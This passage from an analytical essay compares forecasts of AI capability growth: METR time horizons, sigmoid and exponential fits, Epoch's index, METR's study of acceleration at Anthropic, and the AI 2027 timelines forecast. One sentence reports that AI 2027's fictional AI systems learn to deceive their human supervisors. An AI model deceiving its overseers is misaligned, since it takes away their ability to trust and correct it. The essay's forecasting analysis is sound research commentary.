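Ge and colleagues also propose a reason for the slowdown. They treat a model's horizon as the product of two technologies, the base model and reasoning, which means training a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

Base ability (b) and reasoning (r) are both sigmoids in time, and r applies only to models that use reasoning. On this account, progress came from larger models and more data until that approach became too expensive, and then from reasoning, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. After the second date, only a new breakthrough of similar size would keep growth exponential, and Ge and colleagues leave it to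 others to judge how likely one is.

They support the idea with a theorem about the product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially at first, more slowly as each sigmoid levels off, and hardly at all after the last one has passed its inflection point. In this simplified version the growth rate can only fall, whereas METR's measured rate rose after 2024. The fitted model's growth can speed up temporarily because the model includes reasoning as an added bonus, 1 + γ₂r.

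The table gives the errors that Ge and colleagues report for five curves. The last column gives the square root of each error, in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoid | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
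| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single sigmoid has the lowest error partly because it is the only one of the five curves that Ge and colleagues fitted by minimising that error. The exponential version of the two-part model, in the bottom row, becomes an ordinary exponential like METR's if γ₂ is close to zero, so it could have matched or beaten METR's error. Its error is eight times larger because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the AI models' individual successes and failures instead.

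They acknowledge that their two-part model has more parameters than METR's, that the methods optimise different things, and that they tested each curve on the data they used to fit it. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they want to show how fragile the forecasts are rather than make a rigorous forecast of their own. The version for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The evidence in the February paper supports the cautious wording much better than it supports that title.

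### The forecast against the models of 2026

METR has since measured much longer horizons. The table also shows METR's original line, with its doubling time of 207 days.

| Model | Single sigmoid | METR's original line | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | below 4.6 hours | 2 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | below 4.6 hours | 2.6 hours | about 12 hours |
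| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | below 4.6 hours | 3.2 hours | about 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | below 4.6 hours | 5.3 hours | about 40 hours |

The first measurement comes from the original suite, the next two from Time Horizon 1.1, and the last from the November 2026 suite. The Astra figure comes secondhand from Faisal. The change of suite matters, since the January revision alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. But the single sigmoid has still failed as a forecast, because an increase of that size would raise its ceiling only to about seven hours, less than half of Mythos Preview's horizon and about a sixth of Astra's.

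METR's original line was also too low, by about three doublings for Astra. These results are therefore evidence against an imminent plateau, but they do not confirm the 207-day exponential.

Ge and colleagues report that the two-part model stays close to METR's line a little longer, until about 3 July 2026, when that line is between four and five hours, and then flattens. By 6 June 2026, each of the model's two sigmoids has reached at least half its ceiling, so neither can more than double afterwards and the horizon cannot more than quadruple. The plateau is therefore below about 20 hours, which is half of Astra's measured horizon.

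In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander puts the sigmoid paper first in a mock hall of fame of forecasts that predicted a plateau too early. The runners-up are official forecasts, repeated year after year, that solar installations would level off, and United Nations projections that falling birth rates would soon stop falling. Alexander accepts that every exponential ends, but he objects to assuming that it ends just when somebody happens to analyse it.

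He proposes Lindy's Law for trends whose causes nobody understands. It is the rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted t years continues for another s years with probability t / (t + s). Counting from 2019, AI progress has lasted seven years, so the chance that it ends within the next two is 2/9, or 22%.

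The result of applying Lindy's Law depends on when the trend is taken to have started. Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, which Ge and colleagues would put at the arrival of reasoning in September 2024. Under Lindy's Law, a two-year-old trend has an even chance of ending within another two years. The law can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether the past seven years were one trend or two. Alexander also makes a more demanding request, that anyone who predicts a plateau should say what will cause it, using projections of data-centre construction and better algorithms. Ge and colleagues name a cause but don't model either of these.

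### Four growth curves with nearly equal scores

In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted four curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data to see whether it favoured any of them. He did not take a position on whether growth was about to slow.

Moss used item response theory in full, so unlike METR, he also estimated each task's difficulty. He modelled the growth of the models' ability over time with four curves. A straight line means that the horizon grows exponentially, and a quadratic means that it grows superexponentially, as the AI 2027 scenario assumes. A power law can curve upward or downward, and a saturating curve levels off.

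All four curves predicted the results about equally well. Moss compared them with a leave-one-out score, which measures how well a curve predicts results it was not fitted to, and the scores differed by at most about six points. But this score only tests whether a curve can fill gaps within the period that METR measured, which is much easier than predicting the results of later AI models.

Moss then calculated when each curve would reach two thresholds at 50% success. Brackets show 95% intervals. The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures team's work on when AI could take over coding entirely.

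| Growth in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |

The saturating curve almost never reaches a time horizon of either one month or 125 years. The other curves' dates for the one-month horizon are within ten months of each other and their intervals overlap, but the fastest and slowest of these curves reach the 125-year horizon two and a half years apart.

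Moss appears to use a calendar month of about 730 hours, not METR's working month of 167. On his straight line, the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months. If the line reached only 167 hours in September 2028, it would put the best models of December 2025 at about 50 minutes, but METR had measured more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. If it reaches 730 hours in September 2028, it passes METR's working month around the end of 2027.

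A METR researcher replied that the straight line, or a power law that bends slightly upwards, would probably fit better if the data included older models, back to GPT-2. Moss refitted the curves to all the data and found even smaller differences in score, although no smooth curve fitted the faster growth that began in 2024 well. He also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The data barely changed his estimate of that date from his starting assumptions, so METR's results contain practically no information about it.

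He had to treat human completion times as exact, and he warned that this made his intervals too narrow. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) allowed for errors in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less certain. If METR's testers were all unusually fast or slow by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the recent pace, that would move a projected date by a little over four months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. That would make the human times for those tasks too short, and so the newest models' horizons too short as well, which would affect the slope of the trend.

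### Hard and easy tasks of the same length

Moss's second claim is that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because two tasks that each take a person an hour can differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI.

Suppose a model solves a task of average difficulty for its length 80% of the time. With a β of 1, its success rate falls to 20% on a task of the same length that is as hard as an average task 16 times longer. On a task that is easier by the same factor, the rate rises to only 98%, since it cannot exceed 100%. The mean over the three tasks is 66%, so the model would need shorter tasks to succeed on 80% of randomly chosen ones. This problem does not affect METR's headline horizons, which use a 50% success rate, because at 50% the gains and losses cancel out.

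METR had reported an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss calculated 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for randomly chosen ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR reported 42 minutes on the larger suite, while Moss calculated 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and about 5 minutes for randomly chosen ones.

Moss expects the error to move dates by no more than about a year, because it is roughly a constant factor. But in his tables, the date when models reach a one-month horizon at 80% success moves by 20 months on the straight line, from February 2029 to October 2030, and by 11 months on the quadratic, from February 2028 to January 2029.

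METR's researchers disputed the factor of ten. METR fits its logistic curve to every attempt at every task, so a wide spread in difficulty among tasks of the same length flattens the curve, which already lowers the 80% horizon. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the gap came from tasks for which METR had only estimated human times. Moss's method treats an error in such an estimate as a real difference in difficulty, and the statistician recalled that only about 60% of estimates were within a factor of three of measured times.

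Moss conceded that he had been wrong to say METR measures success on tasks of average difficulty, but he did not accept that it measures success on random tasks either. He concluded that a proper estimate would need the individual human timings and that, for now, 80% horizons depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions. His critics have the better explanation for the factor of ten. But two careful reanalyses of nearly the same data moved the 80% horizon in opposite directions, so any forecast that starts from an 80% horizon has a very uncertain starting level.

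### Whether the exponential comes from the scale

Another objection is that METR's method would produce an exponential from almost any steady progress. The critic who described how a developer could game the chart tried to rebuild the trend without knowing which tasks each model had solved, using only each model's overall accuracy, the distribution of task lengths and a β of 0.7 for every model. The result was much the same straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the critic suspected that the logistic formula made this almost inevitable.

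A METR employee replied that the logistic formula did not cause the exponential growth. He replaced it with a much cruder curve, and the horizons still grew exponentially. He added that many other success curves would also show exponential growth, because each has to place the horizon somewhere between the tasks a model nearly always solves and those it nearly always fails.

In an invented suite, tasks are spread evenly over 16 doublings of the time they take humans, from one second to 18 hours. If a model solves every task up to its horizon and none beyond it, its horizon doubles each time it solves another sixteenth of the tasks, which raises its accuracy by 6.25 percentage points. If accuracy rises by the same amount every year, the horizon grows exponentially. The exponential shape therefore depends on measuring tasks by the logarithm of human time. The doubling time is still a real finding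 about AI progress, because the method does not determine how soon the next model solves another sixteenth of the tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption about human time directly in October 2026. METR's logistic formula assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They compared three versions:

- The baseline keeps the straight line and gives every AI model the same β. A METR researcher had already found that this predicts results better than METR's original formula.
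- Model 1 replaces the straight line with a flexible curve that can rise or stay flat but never fall, and that is the same for all AI models.
- Model 2 adds an unknown difficulty for each task, allows related tasks to be similarly hard, and allows repeated attempts by one AI model at one task to resemble each other.

The last feature accounts for the fact that repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. If they were, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual share is 83%, so eight attempts at a task provide far less information than eight independent results would.

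Nguyen and Fithian fitted each version to four fifths of the task families and tested it on the rest. Both new versions did better than the baseline on all 12 measures, but most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The new horizon estimates for six of these models differ considerably from the old ones, and some lie outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, all three versions give nearly the same success curves. The new method therefore changes horizon estimates for the GPT-4 period much more than it changes the starting point of a forecast.

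Their conclusions about validity are limited. They list five conditions for a time horizon to be a good measure of capability. They assume the first three: that the tasks resemble real work, that a single number can describe a model's ability, and that human time is meaningful and well measured. They test whether human time predicts difficulty and whether equal jumps in the horizon mean equal gains in ability. Human time predicts difficulty well across the whole suite, but both conditions fail between 2 and 30 minutes.

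They also found that METR's horizons almost exactly match the abilities estimated by Model 2 once both are on the same scale, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match. METR's horizons match Model 2's own horizons less closely. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability on software tasks than of the length of task a model can complete. If so, a phrase such as "a one-month horizon" means less, even if the trend is sound. This also matters for the tasks of more than 30 hours that METR added in November 2026, because difficulty may not keep rising with human time as it did before. If it levelled off in that range, horizons would jump without much gain in ability.

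### Why the curves separate, and where they lead by the end of 2028

A sigmoid well below its ceiling is practically an exponential. Doubling its ceiling and moving its inflection point one doubling time later hardly changes the early part of the curve, so early data cannot determine either number. Three doubling times before the inflection point, a sigmoid is only 11% below the exponential it initially followed. It is 33% below one doubling time before the inflection point, 50% below at the inflection point and 89% below three doubling times after it. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on the larger suite extends from 47% below the central estimate to 128% above it. One such measurement could easily fail to show a slowdown that was already well under way.

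Upward curves are just as hard to detect in the data. If the largest gap between a quadratic and its best-fitting straight line is a quarter of a doubling over the period of the data, the gap will be more than four doublings once the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. It grows 17-fold because it depends on the square of the time from the middle of the data.

The table extends each curve to the end of 2028. The values for Moss's power law and quadratic are rough interpolations between his two threshold dates. GPT-6 Astra has already passed both curves from Ge and colleagues. The exponential and superexponential curves give values for the end of 2028 that range from 90 hours to about 30,000 hours, which is 15 years of full-time work.

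| Curve | 50% horizon at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid (Ge and colleagues) | 3 to 4.6 hours |
| Base and reasoning sigmoids (Ge and colleagues) | below about 20 hours |
| Saturating curve (Moss) | almost always below 730 hours |
| Exponential, METR's original line, doubling every 207 days | 90 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 207 days from Astra's 40 hours | 690 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 4.3 months (Moss) | 1,300 hours |
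| Exponential, doubling every 3.6 months from Astra's 40 hours | 8,600 hours |
| Power law (Moss) | about 10,000 hours |
| Quadratic (Moss) | about 30,000 hours |

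## Epoch's index of many benchmarks and the faster pace found at Anthropic

All the curves in the previous section describe results on METR's own tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on dozens of benchmarks that other groups designed, so it is a partly separate check on how fast AI models improve. METR also used a version of the index in its November 2026 study of Anthropic.

### How overlapping results put models on one scale

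*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single scale that covers both weak and strong models. The researchers came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which funded the work. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models and excluded any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because the scale depends on the same models being tested on different benchmarks.

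Each model gets an ability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is the same logistic function as in METR's formula. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small gain in ability raises the score a lot.

Here is an invented example with three models and two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1:

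| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not tested |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| New | not tested | 73% |

Old's ability equals the difficulty of the easy benchmark, and Middle's ability is two units higher. Middle's ability is also one unit below the difficulty of the hard benchmark, so the hard benchmark is three units harder than the easy one. New's ability is one unit above the difficulty of the hard benchmark, which puts New four units above Old, although the two models were never tested on the same benchmark.

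Real benchmarks have different slopes, so a computer searches for a combination of abilities, difficulties and slopes that fits all 1,324 scores as closely as possible. Many combinations fit equally well. For example, adding 10 to every ability and difficulty changes none of the predicted scores. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an easy benchmark of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

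On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has one of 2.65. The formula predicts that they score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, but 3% and 65% on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4. Epoch AI's published index uses the same method with newer data and different units, and GPT-5 scores about 150 on it.

A single number cannot capture every difference between models. Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. An index with more programming benchmarks would therefore rank Claude models higher. The formula also counts each benchmark once, however many questions it contains, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight.

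### The projection for October 2028

Among models that set a new record when they came out, ability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A year's gain is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues extended this trend three years from late 2025, which would add about 1.65 units by October 2028 and bring the best models to around 4.4.

To give that number a meaning, they converted it into METR's time horizon. They took models that METR had also measured, fitted a conversion to about 60% of them and tested it on the rest:

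time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The conversion matched METR's horizons fairly well, with an R² of 0.85. It turns the projection for October 2028 into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

The projected horizon depends heavily on whether a week means a calendar week of 168 hours or a working week of 40. Putting 4.4 into the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 calendar weeks or 48 working weeks. The published figure is much closer to 11, so it probably means calendar weeks. If so, the projected horizon is about 2,900 hours, or nearly a year and a half of full-time work, and the interval runs from about 440 to 5,000 hours. The projected horizon is then more than a thousand times GPT-5's measured horizon, far outside the range of models to which Ho and colleagues fitted the conversion.

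The projection has held up well so far. Extending the line from GPT-5 at the same rate gives a horizon of 27 hours for September 2026, while METR's original line gave 5.3 hours. Faisal reported roughly 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The index came closer because its rate of 0.55 units a year means the horizon doubles about every four months, rather than every seven as in METR's line.

Ho and colleagues also checked what the method would have predicted in September 2024. A line fitted to the models available then would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They chose that date as a hard test because reasoning models were just arriving, and every model that later set a record was a reasoning model. The test shows how a new training method can make a forecast too low, but not how accurate the forecasts would be if progress slowed.

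### The change of pace in 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the rate of progress and found one in April 2024. Before then, ability rose by 0.352 units a year; afterwards it rose by 0.689, which is 1.95 times as fast. A forecast based only on models since then adds 2.07 units in three years instead of 1.65, which makes the projected time horizon almost five times as long.

Ho and colleagues tested their method of detecting such changes on simulated data. When progress doubled in speed, the method usually detected the change within two or three months, provided the data were not too noisy. But it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that contained none. They therefore recommend using it only as a prompt for further investigation.

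Other evidence also supports an acceleration in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves to four measures of capability and compares how well each curve predicts data it was not fitted to. Three of the measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. The fourth, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, did not. In Epoch AI's data up to September 2026, the frontier has advanced by about 14 index points a year since September 2024.

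### Why the index looks straight and time horizons look exponential

The index rises in a nearly straight line, while time horizons plotted in hours curve steeply upwards, but both charts show much the same progress. In the conversion formula, ability is part of the exponent, so every gain of 0.19 units doubles the horizon, and steady gains on the index produce regular doublings in hours. METR's formula has the same structure as Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of the time horizon in place of ability and the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty.

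Neither chart shows the true shape of AI progress, because neither scale is the natural one. On the index, the logistic curve determines which gains count as equal. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit, and so does a rise from 88% to 95%. A different S-shaped curve might fit the test results about as well while stretching some parts of the scale and compressing others. Intelligence tests have the same problem, since nobody can show that the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 is as large as the step from 130 to 145.

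Hours are a strange measure of capability, even though they have a true zero and a fixed unit. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours is about seven hours longer than that of Opus 4.5. If capability were proportional to hours, Anthropic would have made more progress in the three months between the two models than the whole field had made from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Similarly, a student may need weeks for a proof that a professor finds in an hour, but few people would conclude that the professor is a hundred times better at mathematics.

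The choice of scale affects statements about speed. "Twice as fast" on the index means a gain of twice as many units a year, and replacing the logistic curve with a different one could make that ratio larger or smaller. The choice need not affect a forecast date, because a forecaster can convert both the trend and the threshold to the new scale.

It also weakens the agreement between the two measures about 2024. Both join older, easier tests to newer, harder ones, and benchmark designers tend to choose problems that distinguish between the models available at the time. If the newer tests suited reasoning models, both lines would bend upwards at the same time for the same reason. The slopes in Epoch AI's formula correct for some of this, but only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve.

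### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. METR accepted no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces METR's list of the data it saw. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, the amount of code written, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

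METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend on METR's chart at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year.

The estimate depends partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones by the names given to METR, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training ended between July and October 2026. Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes new unreleased models.

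Without the unreleased models, the chart could also show a single jump in Anthropic's scores and no other change of pace. The scores jumped with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, when, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*, the company appeared to make half a year's normal progress in two months. thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could read the chart this way. dprkay thinks METR's results rule out a jump alone, but finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. The difference matters for forecasts because only a steeper slope keeps adding extra progress every year.

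METR analysed the scores in other ways and got accelerations of 1.1 to 2.9 times. When it included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most of the staff on the project concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes some disagreement within the team.

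The result was higher than some researchers had expected. thezvi recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR argues in its summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends on growing computing power. Going faster would therefore probably require a large increase in some other input.

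### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration seen in October 2026. If the pace had exactly doubled, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI assistance. METR calls the estimate very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is confident that training compute did not start to grow faster. Staff told METR that AI mainly helps researchers with their work and makes few fully autonomous contributions.

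In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 was half that. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the company by the same factor.

Todd had raised similar doubts about earlier surveys in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Anthropic's researchers reported an average fourfold speed-up from Mythos Preview, but Todd pointed to a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. He thought AI assistance had probably helped too little to explain the jump in Mythos Preview's capabilities.

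Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, calculates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in three steps:

- Capability depends on training compute as well as on better algorithms. If compute grows as before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for total progress to double.
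- Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour must increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the required speed-up is higher still, perhaps about ten times.

The first step agrees with Ho and colleagues, who estimate that better algorithms alone add about 0.3 of the 0.55 units gained each year. That estimate is rough, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5 units. To double the yearly total without faster growth in compute, algorithms would have to add 0.85 units, or 2.8 times as much. The second step depends on a simple economic model in which twice as much labour can make up for half as much experimental compute.

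Cotra notes that the result is close to the employees' figure of 12. But the calculation assumes that AI has doubled the pace, so the match cannot confirm that assumption. It shows only that the employees' very high estimates and METR's much lower figure for the whole company can both be true.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Cotra, the removed evidence included METR's reasons for believing that AI explains most of the current acceleration. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on the removed evidence. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that readers have to trust its judgement more than they ideally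 should.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had a financial interest in how investors saw its progress.

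*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher value plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic reaches the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its share-offering documents that it might meet the threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8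 includes values both below and above 2, so the estimate cannot establish whether the pace has doubled.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but adds that they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

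Anthropic may have been recovering from a slow period. METR lists unusually slow growth between 2023 and 2025 as a reason its estimate might be too high, and the abilities in Ho and colleagues' table support this. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, has an ability of 1.67, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Claude Opus 4 reached 2.26 in May 2025, but OpenAI's o3 had reached 2.51 a month earlier. At 0.55 units a year, the difference put Anthropic more than five months behind the frontier.

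Over those 14 months Anthropic's models gained about 0.5 units a year, compared with 0.69 for the frontier after April 2024. Multiplying Anthropic's rate by 1.9 gives about 0.96 units a year, only about 1.4 times the frontier's rate. METR got the same ratio when it included all developers. A good part of the change at Anthropic could therefore be catching up, without a comparable acceleration across the field. But the calculation uses only two Claude models, and the index may underrate Claude because Claude is weak with images.

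OpenAI's own index rate of 16.4 points a year, however, is close to the 15 that dprkay's reading implies for Anthropic before October 2025, which suggests that Anthropic's baseline was not especially slow. Anthropic's recent 29 points a year would be almost 1.8 times OpenAI's rate. But Anthropic chose the benchmarks in AECI and includes internal ones, so a point on its scale may not equal a point on OpenAI's. The comparison within Ho and colleagues' table is safer because it uses one scale for both companies.

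The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have suggested greater spending as another explanation. METR's finding on training compute rules out the most obvious version, in which Anthropic began to increase the size of its training runs faster, but the company could still have spent more on staff, data or experiments. Spending and AI assistance also overlap. When Anthropic pays for more work by AI agents, its research budget grows, but METR would count the result as acceleration due to AI.

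The benchmarks may exaggerate the change. METR warns that AECI focuses on verifiable tasks, and limits its own conclusion to well-specified work. Naam sees the same bias in any benchmark whose answers a computer must mark right or wrong.

A constant bias of this kind would raise the old and new rates by the same factor and leave their ratio unchanged. It could produce a false acceleration only if it had grown since October 2025, for example because Anthropic trained more heavily on tasks that a computer can score. METR also mentions evidence of the opposite error, that growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

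### What one fast year does to a projection

On a linear index, the time to reach a threshold is the remaining distance divided by the annual rate of improvement, so doubling the rate halves the time. The table shows how long Anthropic would need, under three assumptions, to reach a hypothetical threshold 45 points above its best model of October 2026.

| Pace after October 2026 | Time to gain 45 points |
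|---|---|
| Back to about 15 points a year | 35 months |
| 29 points a year | 19 months |
| 29 points a year at first, with the pace doubling every year | 13 months |

In the first case, the fast year still brings the threshold forward by about 11 months, because Anthropic keeps the extra points it gained, but the time saved stays at that level. In the other two cases, the time saved grows with the distance to the threshold.

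Small differences in slope produce much larger differences in time horizon. If the whole frontier improved 1.3 times as fast as Ho and colleagues assumed, their projected horizon for October 2028 would rise from 17 weeks to two years. At 1.9 times it would be 78 years, and at 3 times about 60,000 years. The last two figures have no practical meaning, because no one could time people on tasks that long. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is therefore too wide to give a useful horizon three years ahead.

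One year is also a short record. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, a three-year forecast based on one year of data typically has an error about 1.6 times as large as one based on five years. A forecaster who extends the recent slope therefore needs a reason to expect that whatever caused it will continue.

AI assistance could be such a reason, because better models can speed up work on their successors. Cotra calculates that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But in Cotra's model, each improvement also takes more work than the last, so the help researchers get from AI has to keep growing just to hold the pace at twice its old level. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study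 and it has little confidence in this finding.

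## AI 2027 and its revisions

A forecast in which AI speeds up its own development needs both a trend and a mechanism that steepens it. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. During 2027 they become better than any programmer, then better than any AI researcher, and finally superintelligent. They also learn to deceive their human supervisors. Humanity survives in only one of the story's two endings.

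*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), one of five research appendices to AI 2027, estimates when the leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder". It defines this as a system that can do any coding task in AI research that the company's best engineer can do, and do it 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per engineer on 5% of its computing power. The system does not have to decide which experiments are worth running. The forecast assumes no catastrophe, supply crisis or deliberate slowdown.

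One of the authors has said that they had mostly finished writing the story before METR published its chart, which is this forecast's main data source. The story's dates therefore did not come from the chart, and the appendix is better read as an argument that those dates were plausible.

### From a 15-minute horizon to a superhuman coder

The simpler of two methods in the appendix starts from METR's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and extrapolates to the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland estimated that horizon at ten years of full-time work, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, partly to allow for the difference between METR's tasks and real projects. Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half.

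Lifland and Jurkovic set the initial doubling time at 4.5 months, between METR's long-run figure of seven months and the shorter doubling time seen since 2024. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic gave the same three outcomes 50%, 40% and 10%.

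The shrinking doubling time has an odd consequence. If the first doubling takes T, the next takes 0.9T, the one after that 0.81T, and so on. The time for n doublings is

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero, so even an unlimited number of doublings takes no more than 10T. The horizon after time t is

h(t) = h₀ × (1 − t/10T)^(−6.58)

where h₀ is the starting horizon and the exponent is log 2 / log 0.9. At t = 10T the bracket reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite. With a T of 4.5 months, that happens 45 months after March 2025, at the end of 2028. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach the forecasters' thresholds, before any help from AI.

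| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
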